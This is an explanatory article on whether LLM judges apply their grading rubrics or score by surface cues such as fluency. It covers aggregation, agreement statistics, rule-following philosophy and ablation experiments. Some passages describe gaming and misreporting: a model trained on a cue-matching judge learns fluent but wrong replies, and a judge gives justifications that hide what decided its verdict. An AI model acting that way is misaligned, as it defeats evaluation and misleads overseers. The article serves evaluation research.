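# Do LLM judges follow their rubrics or match textual cues?

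## What an LLM judge does with a rubric

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score a piece of text or compare two. LLMs also power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers and companies use LLM judges to mark student answers, rate chatbot replies and grade responses to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Many also use the grades as training rewards. The model being trained writes several replies to a question, the judge scores each one, and the training procedure makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

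People can do this grading too, but they are slower and more expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) made an early argument for using a model instead. It compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with human graders on which of two chatbot answers was better. GPT-4 agreed with the humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

Many LLM judges now work from a rubric, a written scoring standard that lists what to look for, how much each item counts and how to combine the results. A score alone doesn't show whether the judge applied the rubric or produced a plausible number from features that good work usually has, such as fluency or a confident tone.

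### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

A judge receives its prompt as one continuous text, which normally contains instructions, the task (such as a user's question), the text to grade, the rubric and a description of the output format. *No Free Labels* (2025) notes that the prompt may also include a reference answer, a sample response to the same question for comparison. References help most when the judge might not know the right answer. In the 2023 study, the judge's error rate in grading mathematics answers fell from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20 when the prompt included a solution that the judge had worked out beforehand without seeing the candidates' answers.

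Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a medicine, and a judge grades the reply with this rubric:

- 5 points for the correct maximum dose
- 3 points for a warning about the liver
- 2 points for plain language
- If the dose is wrong, the total cannot exceed 3.

Each requirement that earns points is a criterion. The aggregation rule is the part of a rubric that turns criterion scores into one number. Here, it adds the points and limits the total, and that limit is called a cap.

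All the criteria here are binary, meaning that a reply either meets them or does not. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for this kind of grading, also supports ordinal criteria, which have ordered levels such as 1 to 5, and nominal criteria, which sort a text into unordered categories. A criterion can also have a negative weight, so that a reply loses points when the judge finds a specified fault.

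The judge's output can be a digit, the word "met" or "not met", the label of the better text, or a structured list with one verdict per criterion. The judge often adds a sentence of justification, which is usually not used to calculate the score.

### Ways of asking for a judgment

In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one text and grades it. In pairwise comparison, it sees two and picks the better one or declares a tie. Comparing pairs makes small differences easier to catch, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, so 25 chatbots form 300 pairs for every question. Pairwise comparison also loses information. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a pairwise label records only which response was better overall, while pointwise verdicts preserve which criteria each response satisfied. For the medicine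 rubric, "reply B is better" doesn't show whether B had the right dose or was just easier to read.

The number of scores is a separate choice. A holistic judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single grade. An analytic judge returns a verdict on each criterion, and ordinary software computes the total. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried both methods for producing training rewards, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the judge and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the learner. In the analytic version, called explicit aggregation, the judge checked each criterion independently and a formula combined the verdicts, weighting criteria labelled essential at 1.0, important at 0.7 and optional at 0.3. In the holistic version, called implicit aggregation, the judge received all the criteria with their labels and gave the reply one rating from 1 to 10.

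The implicit version, in which the judge combines the criteria into a single rating, trained the better model overall, and Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle. These are practical reasons to let the judge do the combining, but they come with a loss of transparency. Anyone can check a sum computed from separate verdicts. When the judge gives only a single rating, the weights and any cap matter only if the model applies them, and the output doesn't show whether it did.

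A grader can get a separate verdict on each criterion by putting the whole rubric in one prompt and asking for a list of verdicts, or by sending a fresh prompt for each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch use separate prompts to keep the judgment of one quality from affecting the next. Separate prompts require many more calls to the model. *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on the care of patients with a cancer of the upper throat, uses a criterion-specific prompt and needs 1,726 verdicts on 103 consultation items for each model it tests.

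### How a rating comes out of a model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it selects one. So when a judge is about to write a rating from 1 to 5, each of the five digits has a probability. The simplest way to get a rating is to take the most likely digit, or draw one at random according to the probabilities, and then discard the probabilities.

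Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, found two drawbacks in this. On some tasks one digit, such as 3, dominated the scores. The models also tended to give whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many texts tied. Their remedy was to keep the whole distribution and compute the expected rating:

expected rating = Σ s · P(s)

Here s is a permitted score and P(s) is the probability that the model assigns to it. Suppose a judge gives one summary a 3 with probability 0.6, a 4 with 0.3 and a 5 with 0.1. The expected rating is 1.8 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 3.5. If it gives another summary a 3 with probability 0.6, a 2 with 0.3 and a 1 with 0.1, the expected rating is 2.5. The most likely score is 3 for both summaries, so only the expected rating distinguishes them.

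The calculation needs the probabilities, which some companies withhold. They were not available for GPT-4 in 2023, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 ratings per text and used the frequencies as estimates. When the probabilities are available, a single pass through the model is enough. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, read ratings this way from six sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. The digits 1 to 5 together had at least 0.9997 of the probability in every run, so ignoring other tokens and rescaling the five probabilities to sum to one lost almost nothing.

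The expected rating also tends to match human preferences better. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested GPT-4o and three small open models as judges in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* and found that the mean of the distribution beat its most likely value in 92 of 120 comparisons. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, reported that scoring from the distribution usually outperforms taking one decoded score. Much of the advantage comes from breaking ties. But when Wang and colleagues had the judge write out its reasoning before the rating, the distribution narrowed sharply. For GPT-4o scoring single replies on one benchmark, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reasoning largely determines the rating before the model writes it, so the mean and the most likely value nearly coincide.

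For a binary criterion that scores 1 if met and 0 if not, the expected rating is the probability of "met". This makes the expected rating a sensitive measure for experiments on judges, because a change to the rubric may shift it from 0.95 to 0.70 without changing the printed verdict.

### How verdicts become a total

Analytic rubrics with binary criteria nearly always use some form of weighted sum, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) still describes summing or averaging as the default for training rewards. Write wᵢ for the weight of criterion i, and let zᵢ be 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. When all weights are positive,

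score = Σ wᵢzᵢ / Σ wᵢ

which is the share of the available points that the text earned.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026), a recent example, tests how chatbots respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It has 718 simulated conversations and 6,901 binary criteria, each with a clinician-assigned weight from 1 to 20. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each receive the conversation and its whole rubric in one prompt, with instructions to treat a partly met criterion as not met and to consider each criterion independently. Each judge returns a verdict and a short justification for every criterion, and the formula computes the score from the majority verdicts. The best of 25 chatbots earned 88.4% of the weighted points and the median one 71.4%. Reference responses that clinicians had revised or written earned 98.7%,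 so it is at least possible to satisfy the rubrics.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has become a common template for medical rubrics. It contains 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A negative criterion describes a fault, so the judge marks it "met" when the fault is present. The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available, so a perfect reply scores 1.

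*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a clinician asks a chatbot about a haemophilia patient with a joint bleed and falling blood pressure. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user at the start to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for specific dosing of the clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The chatbot mentioned fluids but did not tell the user to call for help or give specific dosing, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 points out of 25, or −0.12. Opening with a call for help would have raised the score to 17 points, or 0.68, because the rubric in effect counts that omission twice.

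Descriptions of HealthBench differ on how it handles negative scores. The pseudocode in Ravichandran and colleagues raises each conversation's negative score to 0. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), individual conversations can keep negative scores, and only the average over all conversations has a minimum of 0. Under the second description, a dangerous reply can lower the average more than an empty one.

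Under a plain weighted sum, a response that misses a critical criterion can make up the points on easier ones, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls compensation. The cap in the medicine rubric guards against this. Suppose Reply 1 is fluent and includes the liver warning but gets the dose wrong, while Reply 2 is clumsy and omits the warning but gets the dose right.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
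|---|---|---|
| Correct maximum dose (5) | 0 | 5 |
| Liver warning (3) | 3 | 0 |
| Plain language (2) | 2 | 0 |
| Sum | 5 | 5 |
| Total after the cap | 3 | 5 |

The cap turns a tie into a two-point win for the clumsy reply, although a reader who knew nothing about the medicine would probably prefer the fluent one. Rubrics in actual use can be harsher. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response fails one criterion marked as essential or only partly satisfies two of them. Under that rule, Reply 1 would get zero if the dose were marked as essential.

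How much of this the model has to do depends on the setup. An analytic judge answers three questions about each reply, and a line of code applies the cap without error. A holistic judge has to detect the wrong dose, account for the limit it puts on the total, and keep the score at 3 even though the reply looks good in every other way.

### Why people trust the scores

Developers usually accept a judge because its scores agree with those of people. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) is a typical example. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, assessed whether a proposed scientific law passed a set of validity checks, and reached a kappa of 0.82 with the combined labels of five experts. Pairs of experts reached between 0.82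 and 0.91 with each other, and the paper takes this kind of match as support for using its judges at scale. Rein and colleagues report agreement of 0.732 between their panel of judges and individual clinicians, compared with 0.640 among the clinicians. They add that the evidence linking the total score to clinicians' overall judgment of a reply is weak.

Measures of agreement between a judge and human raters are useful, but they depend on who the raters are. Narayanan compared the largest Qwen2.5 judge in the study, with 32 billion parameters, against two groups that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's average correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers, even though the crowdworkers were consistent with one another.

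Agreement on scores also doesn't show how a judge reached them. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored how well AI models behaved in 50 test scenarios on a scale of 1 to 5, and five people rated each scenario on the same scale. The judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the human averages. The judge and the people also marked which of the listed criteria applied, but they agreed much less on these. Their F1 score, where 1 means perfect overlap, was 0.69 for signs of good behaviour and 0.11 for signs of bad behaviour. Only 8 of the 50 scenarios were clear failures, so the lower figure may rest on few cases. Petrova and Burden suggest that the gap could come from ambiguous criteria, differences in how people and models read behaviour, or the design of the rating form.

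## The difference between executing a rule and matching cues

Two graders can give the same scores for different reasons. One might check the dose in every reply about a medicine, while the other gives high marks to replies that sound expert. Their scores will look alike as long as expert-sounding replies usually have the right dose. Philosophers and legal theorists described this problem decades before LLM judges existed, and their distinctions help state exactly what following a rubric would involve.

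### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two schools in Denmark that teach English from different grammars. Both grammars allow exactly the same sentences, so the boys from the two schools end up sounding alike. Each grammar fits every boy's speech, in that it describes the speech correctly, but it guides only the boys who learned it, because a rule guides behaviour only when it helps cause that behaviour.

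Quine also required that the person know the rule and be able to state it. An LLM judge easily meets this condition because it has the rubric in its prompt and can repeat it word for word. The causal condition is harder to meet. A rubric guides a judge only if the score depends on the rubric's content.

The linguist Noam Chomsky held that native speakers follow grammatical rules they cannot state. Quine asked what evidence could show that a speaker follows one set of rules rather than another that allows the same sentences. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered this challenge, but disagrees with it. LLM judges are an easier case than Quine's because a rubric and a feature such as fluency sometimes call for different scores, and the judge's score is then evidence of which one it follows.

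The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer built an account of rules around cases like this, in which a rule and its purpose lead to different decisions. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991), which summarizes the account in his book *Playing by the Rules*, uses the example of a restaurant with the rule "No dogs allowed", whose purpose is presumably to spare diners a nuisance. The rule is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it doesn't keep out bears or pigs. A doorkeeper who decides each case by the purpose would admit the guide dog and turn away the bear. One who follows the rule would turn away the guide dog, even though that seems the wrong result. Both would turn away an ordinary badly behaved dog.

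Schauer calls a rule an entrenched generalization, meaning one that people apply even where it serves its purpose badly. DeCew, reviewing the book, notes that over- and under-inclusive rules are not defective on this account. Schauer also describes a continuum between following rules and deciding case by case, with some people in between who decide case by case but count the value of having a rule among their reasons.

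The dose criterion in the medicine rubric also has a purpose, to keep patients from harm. A reply that gives no dose but tells the user to check the leaflet and call a pharmacist may serve that purpose while failing the criterion. A judge that awards the 5 points anyway departs from the rubric, perhaps sensibly. Awarding them because the reply is well written is a different fault, though it would produce the same score.

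### What counts as a cue

In rule execution, the content of the rubric determines the verdict, even when other features of the text favor a different one. A cue is a feature of the text or prompt that tends to go with a score but is not what the rubric asks about, commonly length, fluency or a confident tone. In cue-matching, these features determine the score. A divergence case is an item on which the rubric and the usual cues lead to different verdicts, such as a fluent reply that gives the wrong dose.

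The same feature of a text can be an irrelevant cue under one criterion and the thing being judged under another. Fluent wording has no bearing on whether a dose is correct, but it matters for a criterion such as "plain language". *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) makes this point about edits. Making a formal text casual, for example, should affect a verdict on its tone but not a verdict on whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. The correct verdict can change when two words are replaced and stay the same when a whole paragraph is rewritten, so the size of an edit doesn't show whether the verdict should change.

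Cues may also come from the rubric's wording. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which is unrelated to the similarly titled 2023 study of GPT-4, trained a probe to predict judges' verdicts from the rubric text alone, and the probe beat chance. This is weak evidence of cue-matching, because even a perfect judge would mark harder criteria "not met" more often, and a probe could learn to recognise those criteria from their wording. The paper reports an association and does not claim a causal effect.

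### Simulating a grader

A language model learns to predict text, so when its prompt calls for a rating, it produces the number that a grader would probably write. In that sense, LLM judges only simulate grading, as people often suspect. But this doesn't explain how they arrive at the number.

Suppose a model learns to predict the scores of a grader who always applies the cap in the medicine rubric. If it relies on fluency, it will be wrong about every fluent reply with a bad dose. To predict this grader reliably, it has to find the dose, check it and limit the total, which is executing the rubric. If the grader instead tends to overlook wrong doses in fluent replies, the model will predict best by overlooking them too. Training on prediction can therefore produce either kind of judge, depending partly on whose scores the model learned to predict.

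Models trained on prediction have clearly learned general procedures in some cases. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a small transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network first memorised its examples. With more training, it developed a method based on trigonometry that also worked for sums that weren't in its training data.

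Stating a rule in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, gave models a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and had them write out the state of the calculation after every step, then the sum. On 100 pairs of five-digit numbers, the open model Qwen3-32B got 90 sums right, but only 24 of those came with a correct sequence of steps. It must have reached many of the other 66 partly by some other route, although a copying slip in the written steps would also count as a failure.

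Barman and colleagues also asked models yes-or-no geometry questions, which are closer to judging a binary criterion. The prompt stated the test to apply, such as how to check whether three points lie on a line, and asked the model to show its working. Of the models they tested, only Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B gave sound working for nearly all their correct answers. A model can easily get a yes-or-no question right by luck, and the same is true of a "met" or "not met" verdict.

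*Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (2023) had raised the same concern about chatbots with rules in their prompts, such as a shop assistant that should discuss only shoes. It argued that a chatbot's behaviour should depend on the rules themselves, because a chatbot that responds to spurious cues can appear to follow the rules.

### Why agreement rates hide the difference

Suppose a judge only has to decide whether each of 100 replies to the medicine question meets the dose criterion. With ten exceptions, the fluent replies give the right dose and the clumsy ones don't.

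| Type of reply | Number | Correct verdict | Verdict from fluency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, right dose | 45 | met | met |
| Clumsy, wrong dose | 45 | not met | not met |
| Fluent, wrong dose | 5 | not met | met |
| Clumsy, right dose | 5 | met | not met |

A pure cue-matcher, which goes by fluency alone, is right on 90% of the replies. A rule-follower that checks every dose but makes random errors 5% of the time is right on 95%. With only 100 replies, that gap could easily be due to chance. On the ten divergence cases, the cue-matcher scores 0% and the rule-follower averages 95%. A judge with a 5% error rate would get five or fewer of those ten right less than once in 10,000 attempts, so a few divergence cases can separate the two.

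More generally, let d be the share of divergence cases and e the rule-follower's error rate:

| | Cue-matcher | Rule-follower |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 1 − d | 1 − e |
| Accuracy on divergence cases | 0 | 1 − e |

The overall gap is d − e, which is negative when divergence cases are rarer than the rule-follower's errors. If three cases in 100 are divergence cases, the cue-matcher is right on 97%, and a developer who chose judges by agreement would pick it over the judge that checks doses.

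Correcting for chance agreement doesn't solve the problem. Half the correct verdicts in the first table are "met", so the cue-matcher's Cohen's kappa is 0.80. GPT-5.4 mini's kappa with experts on scientific laws was only slightly higher, at 0.82. That judge may well have applied its checks properly, but we can't tell that from a kappa this size.

The share of divergence cases can also change after validation. If a judge rewards fluency, a model trained on its scores learns to write fluently whether or not the dose is correct, and fluent replies with wrong doses become more common. If divergence cases rose to 40 in 100, the same cue-matcher would be right only 60% of the time. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports a related gap between validation and use. Natural-looking rubric edits left judges' benchmark performance intact but reduced their accuracy in the domain of interest by up to 27.9%.

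In real data, simple cues are weaker than fluency is in this example. Chen and colleagues predicted the labels in five public datasets from surface form alone and matched 55% to 67% of them, where guessing between two responses would match about 50%. The figure was 67.4% for the human votes in MT-Bench, the set of chatbot comparisons used in the 2023 study of GPT-4. An LLM judge can pick up subtler cues than these predictors could, such as an expert's vocabulary, so it could probably match more labels using cues alone. Removing one cue can also create another. RewardBench, a test set for models that produce training rewards, was designed so that preferred responses would not be longer than rejected ones, and as a result choosing the shorter response was right 59.7% of the time.

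Low agreement with human raters is ambiguous too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges fell short of human raters where a score level seemed to depend on knowledge that the rubric left out. For instance, raters of essays by English learners may compare each essay with other learners' work. A judge that executes the rule as written would then disagree with them. The data could not separate this explanation from others, such as the judges' tendency to avoid top scores.

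### Kripke's objection

Divergence cases can rule out fluency, length or any other cue that an experimenter thinks to test. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke raised a deeper doubt, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out in detail. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic replies that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

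x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both functions. The sceptic lets you assume perfect memory and full knowledge of your own mind, then asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant addition. The sceptic questions whether any such fact exists, so better evidence about your past would not help.

One reply is that you mean addition because you are disposed to answer with the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains why many philosophers find this inadequate. Some numbers are too large for any person to add, so nobody is disposed to answer with their sum, and a version of quus can differ from addition only for those numbers. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Jared Warren has proposed counting only stable dispositions under normal conditions, when the person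 is clear-headed. Critics answer that no description of those conditions can exclude every quus-like function without assuming that the person means addition. David Lewis argued instead that addition is the more natural function, since the definition of quus needs an extra "otherwise". It is unclear, though, whether naturalness in his sense applies to mathematical functions.

Kripke's solution, which he found in Wittgenstein, is that we can say someone means addition when their answers agree with the community's in enough cases. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies this idea to language models and argues that a machine can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where others can correct you and ask you to justify yourself. Barman and colleagues conclude that success on a finite benchmark, even one with unfamiliar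 items, does not establish that a model has acquired the rule for further cases.

The same doubt applies to an LLM judge's record. A judge that gives correct verdicts on a thousand short replies may be following the rubric, or it may be following the rule "apply the rubric to replies under 5,000 words and give everything else a 3". No set of tests can exclude every rule of this kind.

But the objection applies equally to human examiners, and nobody concludes from it that examiners can't follow a marking scheme. The narrower, practical question is whether a judge's verdicts depend on the rubric or on some identifiable alternative, over the kind of text it will grade. Experimenters can test each alternative by changing one thing, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the verdicts change as expected. Such tests justify some confidence within the range they cover, which experimenters can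 extend. Barman and colleagues did this by keeping the addition rule constant and lengthening the numbers. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% at five digits to 39% at 35, so testing only short sums would have overstated its accuracy on longer ones.

The point about shared practice also matters less here, because the people who write and review a rubric set the standard of correctness and can correct the judge's verdicts. We don't need to settle whether a judge that reliably meets their standard is "following" it in the full philosophical sense.

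### Four tests

If a rubric's content controls a judge's verdicts, changing the content should change the verdicts. This property is called criterion sensitivity. Suppose an experimenter changes the maximum dose in the medicine rubric from 4 grams to 3. A reply that gives the maximum as 4 grams should then lose its 5 points.

In *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*, Uyar tested the difference between executing a rule and matching cues with pairs of short biographies. Both biographies in a pair were true, and only the weights in the rubric decided which should win. Each pair came with an original rubric, two paraphrases and a version that reversed the winner. Qwen2.5-14B chose correctly under the original rubric for 78.3% of pairs, but under all four versions for only 49.8%. When it was right under the original, it was also right under the reversed version 74.0% of the time.

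The paraphrases test invariance, meaning that the verdict stays the same when only irrelevant things change. A judge needs both invariance and sensitivity. One that marks everything "met" is perfectly invariant but has no sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has the opposite problem. Chen and colleagues prove that neither property limits the other, so evidence that a judge ignores length and formatting doesn't show whether it notices a wrong dose.

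Chen and colleagues also measured both properties by editing the text and keeping the criterion fixed. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence, and human annotators determined which edits should change the verdict. On average across seven judges, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed after only 31.9% of relevant ones. These verdicts came from applying a cut-off to graded scores, so some edits may have changed a score without moving it across the cut-off.

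Rubrics with several criteria also need a test of whether the judge's overall score follows from its criterion scores. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure for this called schematic adherence, the share of variance in a judge's overall scores that its criterion scores explain. A low value suggests that something outside the rubric affects the overall score, or that the analysis doesn't capture the aggregation rule. For example, a linear formula would fit poorly if the judge correctly applied a cap on the overall score.

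*What makes the whole?* reports that criterion scores explained between 75.5% and 93.4% of the variance in overall scores. This close fit does not prove that the judges executed the rubric, because it would also appear if a good impression of a reply raised every criterion score and the total together. When the experimenters deliberately made one quality of a text worse, they found that a close fit does not imply sensitivity to the change.

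The last test is whether a judge's stated reasons produced its verdict. Asking the judge can't settle this, because its answer is another stated reason that would need checking. An experiment can instead change a cue and compare the effect on the verdict with the judge's explanation. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) swaps labels such as "human" and "LLM" between two responses, then records how often the verdict changes and how often the justification mentions the label. If the verdict follows the label but the justification discusses only accuracy, the stated reason is not what decided the verdict.

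A judge that fails this last test is not necessarily matching cues, since it could apply the rubric correctly and explain its scores badly. But a developer can't use that judge's justifications to check its scores.

### Execution, cue-matching or a mixture

There are three broad views of how LLM judges work. The execution view is that a capable judge applies the rubric and its mistakes are slips, which should be no more common on divergence cases (where the rubric and the textual cues favor different scores) than elsewhere. The cue-matching view is that the rubric does little beyond setting the topic and scale, so errors concentrate on divergence cases. The mixture view is that both processes contribute, in proportions that vary with the task and model.

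Psychologists have a formula for such mixtures in people. Seitz, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying similarity- and rule-based processes in quantitative judgments*, model a person's estimate as

judgment = α × (estimate from similarity) + (1 − α) × (estimate from the rule)

where similarity means resemblance to examples the person has already seen, and α is a number between 0 and 1. It can represent a blend within each judgment or the chance of using one process instead of the other on a given occasion. Suppose an LLM judge switches at random, using fluency for half the replies in the first table and the dose criterion, with its 5% error rate, for the other half. It would be right on 92.5% overall, midway between the two pure types, and on 47.5% of the divergence cases.

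Judging by similarity and applying a rule often lead to the same estimates, so Seitz and colleagues included items with extreme values, for which the two make very different predictions. The equivalent for LLM judges is to build cases where following the rubric and matching cues would lead to different verdicts, instead of waiting for such cases to turn up in ordinary data.

People can mix rule-following with similarity matching even when they know a perfect rule. In the experiments in *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (Brumby and Hahn, 2017), participants learned that an object belonged to a category if it had three particular features, then saw examples and classified new objects. Some of the new objects resembled the examples in features irrelevant to the rule. Judging by resemblance alone would have been right only half the time, but participants made just 5% to 9% errors, so they were clearly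 using the rule. However, they were faster to accept objects that fitted the rule when those objects also looked like the examples, and feedback on their answers did not remove the effect.

That influence showed up in response times, but error rates alone would not have revealed it. The probability an LLM judge assigns to "met" can similarly reveal an influence of fluent wording that is too weak to change the printed verdict but could change it on a closer case.

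## Whether removing or changing the criteria changes the verdict

An experimenter can test whether a rubric controls a judge's verdicts by deleting part of the rubric or changing what it requires, while keeping the judge and the texts the same.

Deleting a criterion from a rubric is easy, but the result can be hard to interpret. Suppose a judge grades replies for plain language, first with a paragraph defining the term and then without it, and the scores barely change. The judge may have ignored the definition, or it may have followed it but would have applied the same standard without it. Deletion can distinguish these only if the rubric required something the judge would not have checked on its own. Changing a criterion so that the correct verdict changes avoids this problem, because a judge that follows the rubric must then give a different verdict.

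### Grading with less of the rubric

In *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2024), Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues gave judges the same texts with three amounts of guidance. The shortest prompt asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5. A longer one added the name of a criterion, such as "logicality", and the longest also defined the criterion and described each score. The texts came from eight datasets of summaries, stories, dialogue and worked solutions that people had rated, so the researchers could measure how closely each judge's scores correlated with the human ratings.

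They also scored the texts without asking for a judgment at all, using perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier text))

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4. This score depends only on how predictable the text is to the model, so conventional, fluent writing has low perplexity.

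| Judge | Perplexity | Score only | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest judge, adding the definitions and score descriptions to the criterion's name raised the correlation by only 0.001. Phi-3 Medium did worse with them, and for Mistral, perplexity did better than every prompt. On criteria about how well a text is written, perplexity's correlation averaged 0.51, compared with 0.44 for prompted judges.

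Full rubrics helped more when the criteria were unusual. On one set of stories rated by people for qualities such as relatedness, the average correlation rose from 0.193 with the shortest prompt to 0.340 with the full rubric. On step-by-step reasoning problems, it rose from 0.294 to 0.392. The judges could probably already apply familiar criteria such as fluency without a definition, so the full rubric added less for those.

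Correlation with human ratings is also an indirect measure of whether the rubric changed the verdicts. Two sets of scores can match human ratings equally well and still disagree about many individual texts. Murugadoss and colleagues found that, on average, full rubrics brought these older judges only slightly closer to human ratings than the criterion's name alone did. This result doesn't show how many verdicts the rubrics changed.

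Removing the criteria had a much larger effect in an experiment whose rubric contained a requirement that the judges tended not to check unprompted. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 grade 72 reports on security weaknesses in simulated cloud systems. The judge saw a full inventory of each system, and 12 of the reports left out a weakness that they should have mentioned. Using a checklist of six yes-or-no questions, Sonnet 5.5 failed every flawed report. When asked for a verdict without a rubric, it passed all 12 incomplete reports, while Haiku 5.5 passed 83.3% of them and Opus 5.5 passed 75.0%.

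Removing only some of the questions had a smaller effect. With four of the six, Sonnet 5.5 caught 74.0% of the flawed reports, and with two it caught 52.1%, while it still passed 95.8% of the correct ones. The judges could evidently compare a report with the inventory, because they did so when a question required it, but a bare request for a verdict doesn't include the requirement that a report be complete.

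### When the official answer stays in the prompt

Many marking schemes combine criteria with an official answer. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested which matters more, using answers to questions from Taiwanese national exams. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. On twelve questions, they graded the same answers three times: with the official answer and the criteria, with the official answer alone, and with neither.

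Lin measured agreement among the six judges with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = V(answers) / [V(answers) + V(judges) + V(residual)]

V stands for variance. V(judges) is large when some judges are more lenient than others, and V(residual) is large when judges disagree about particular answers. An ICC of 1 means that all judges give each answer the same score.

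The ICC can fall when judges give different answers more similar scores, even if the judges disagree with each other no more than before. Suppose their disagreements contribute a variance of 0.01. If the variance between the scores of different answers drops from 0.09 to 0.01, the ICC falls from 0.90 to 0.50. Lin found this pattern on six other questions that had no published rubric. The judges disagreed about as much as elsewhere, but the answers' average scores had a standard deviation of only 0.043 of full marks, and the ICC was 0.466.

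| What the judge received | ICC | Average score compared with the full version |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 | – |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 of full marks |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 of full marks |

Once the judges had the official answer, the criteria and levels made almost no measurable difference. Without it, the judges in effect had to solve each question before grading it, and the outcome depended on whether they could. A mathematics question and a civics question kept their full spread of scores, while the spread on questions that a judge could check only against the official answer shrank to about a third. When the official answer was missing, more reasoning effort also brought the scores closer to those given under the full rubric.

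Some criteria require the judge to compare the answer with the key, so a judge that relies on the key may still be following the rubric. To award 5 points for the correct maximum dose, for example, a judge mostly has to compare the dose in the reply with the one in the key. Another judge might instead reward any answer that resembles the key, including its wording. Six judges that did this would also agree with one another, so the ICC can't distinguish the two cases. A better test would keep the key and change the criteria, for example by giving full marks to a valid method that the key doesn't use.

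The evidence is also weaker than the count of twelve questions suggests. Three of the twelve are writing tasks with no official answer, so removing the criteria already left the judges with only the question and the essay. Lin's figures on the spread of scores come from the five questions that clearly separated the answers. No human marker graded anything. Lin did check that blank answers scored zero and that official answers averaged 0.990 of full marks, but this is little evidence of how well the judges award partial credit. Two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave similar scores under the full rubrics, but Lin didn't repeat the deletions with them.

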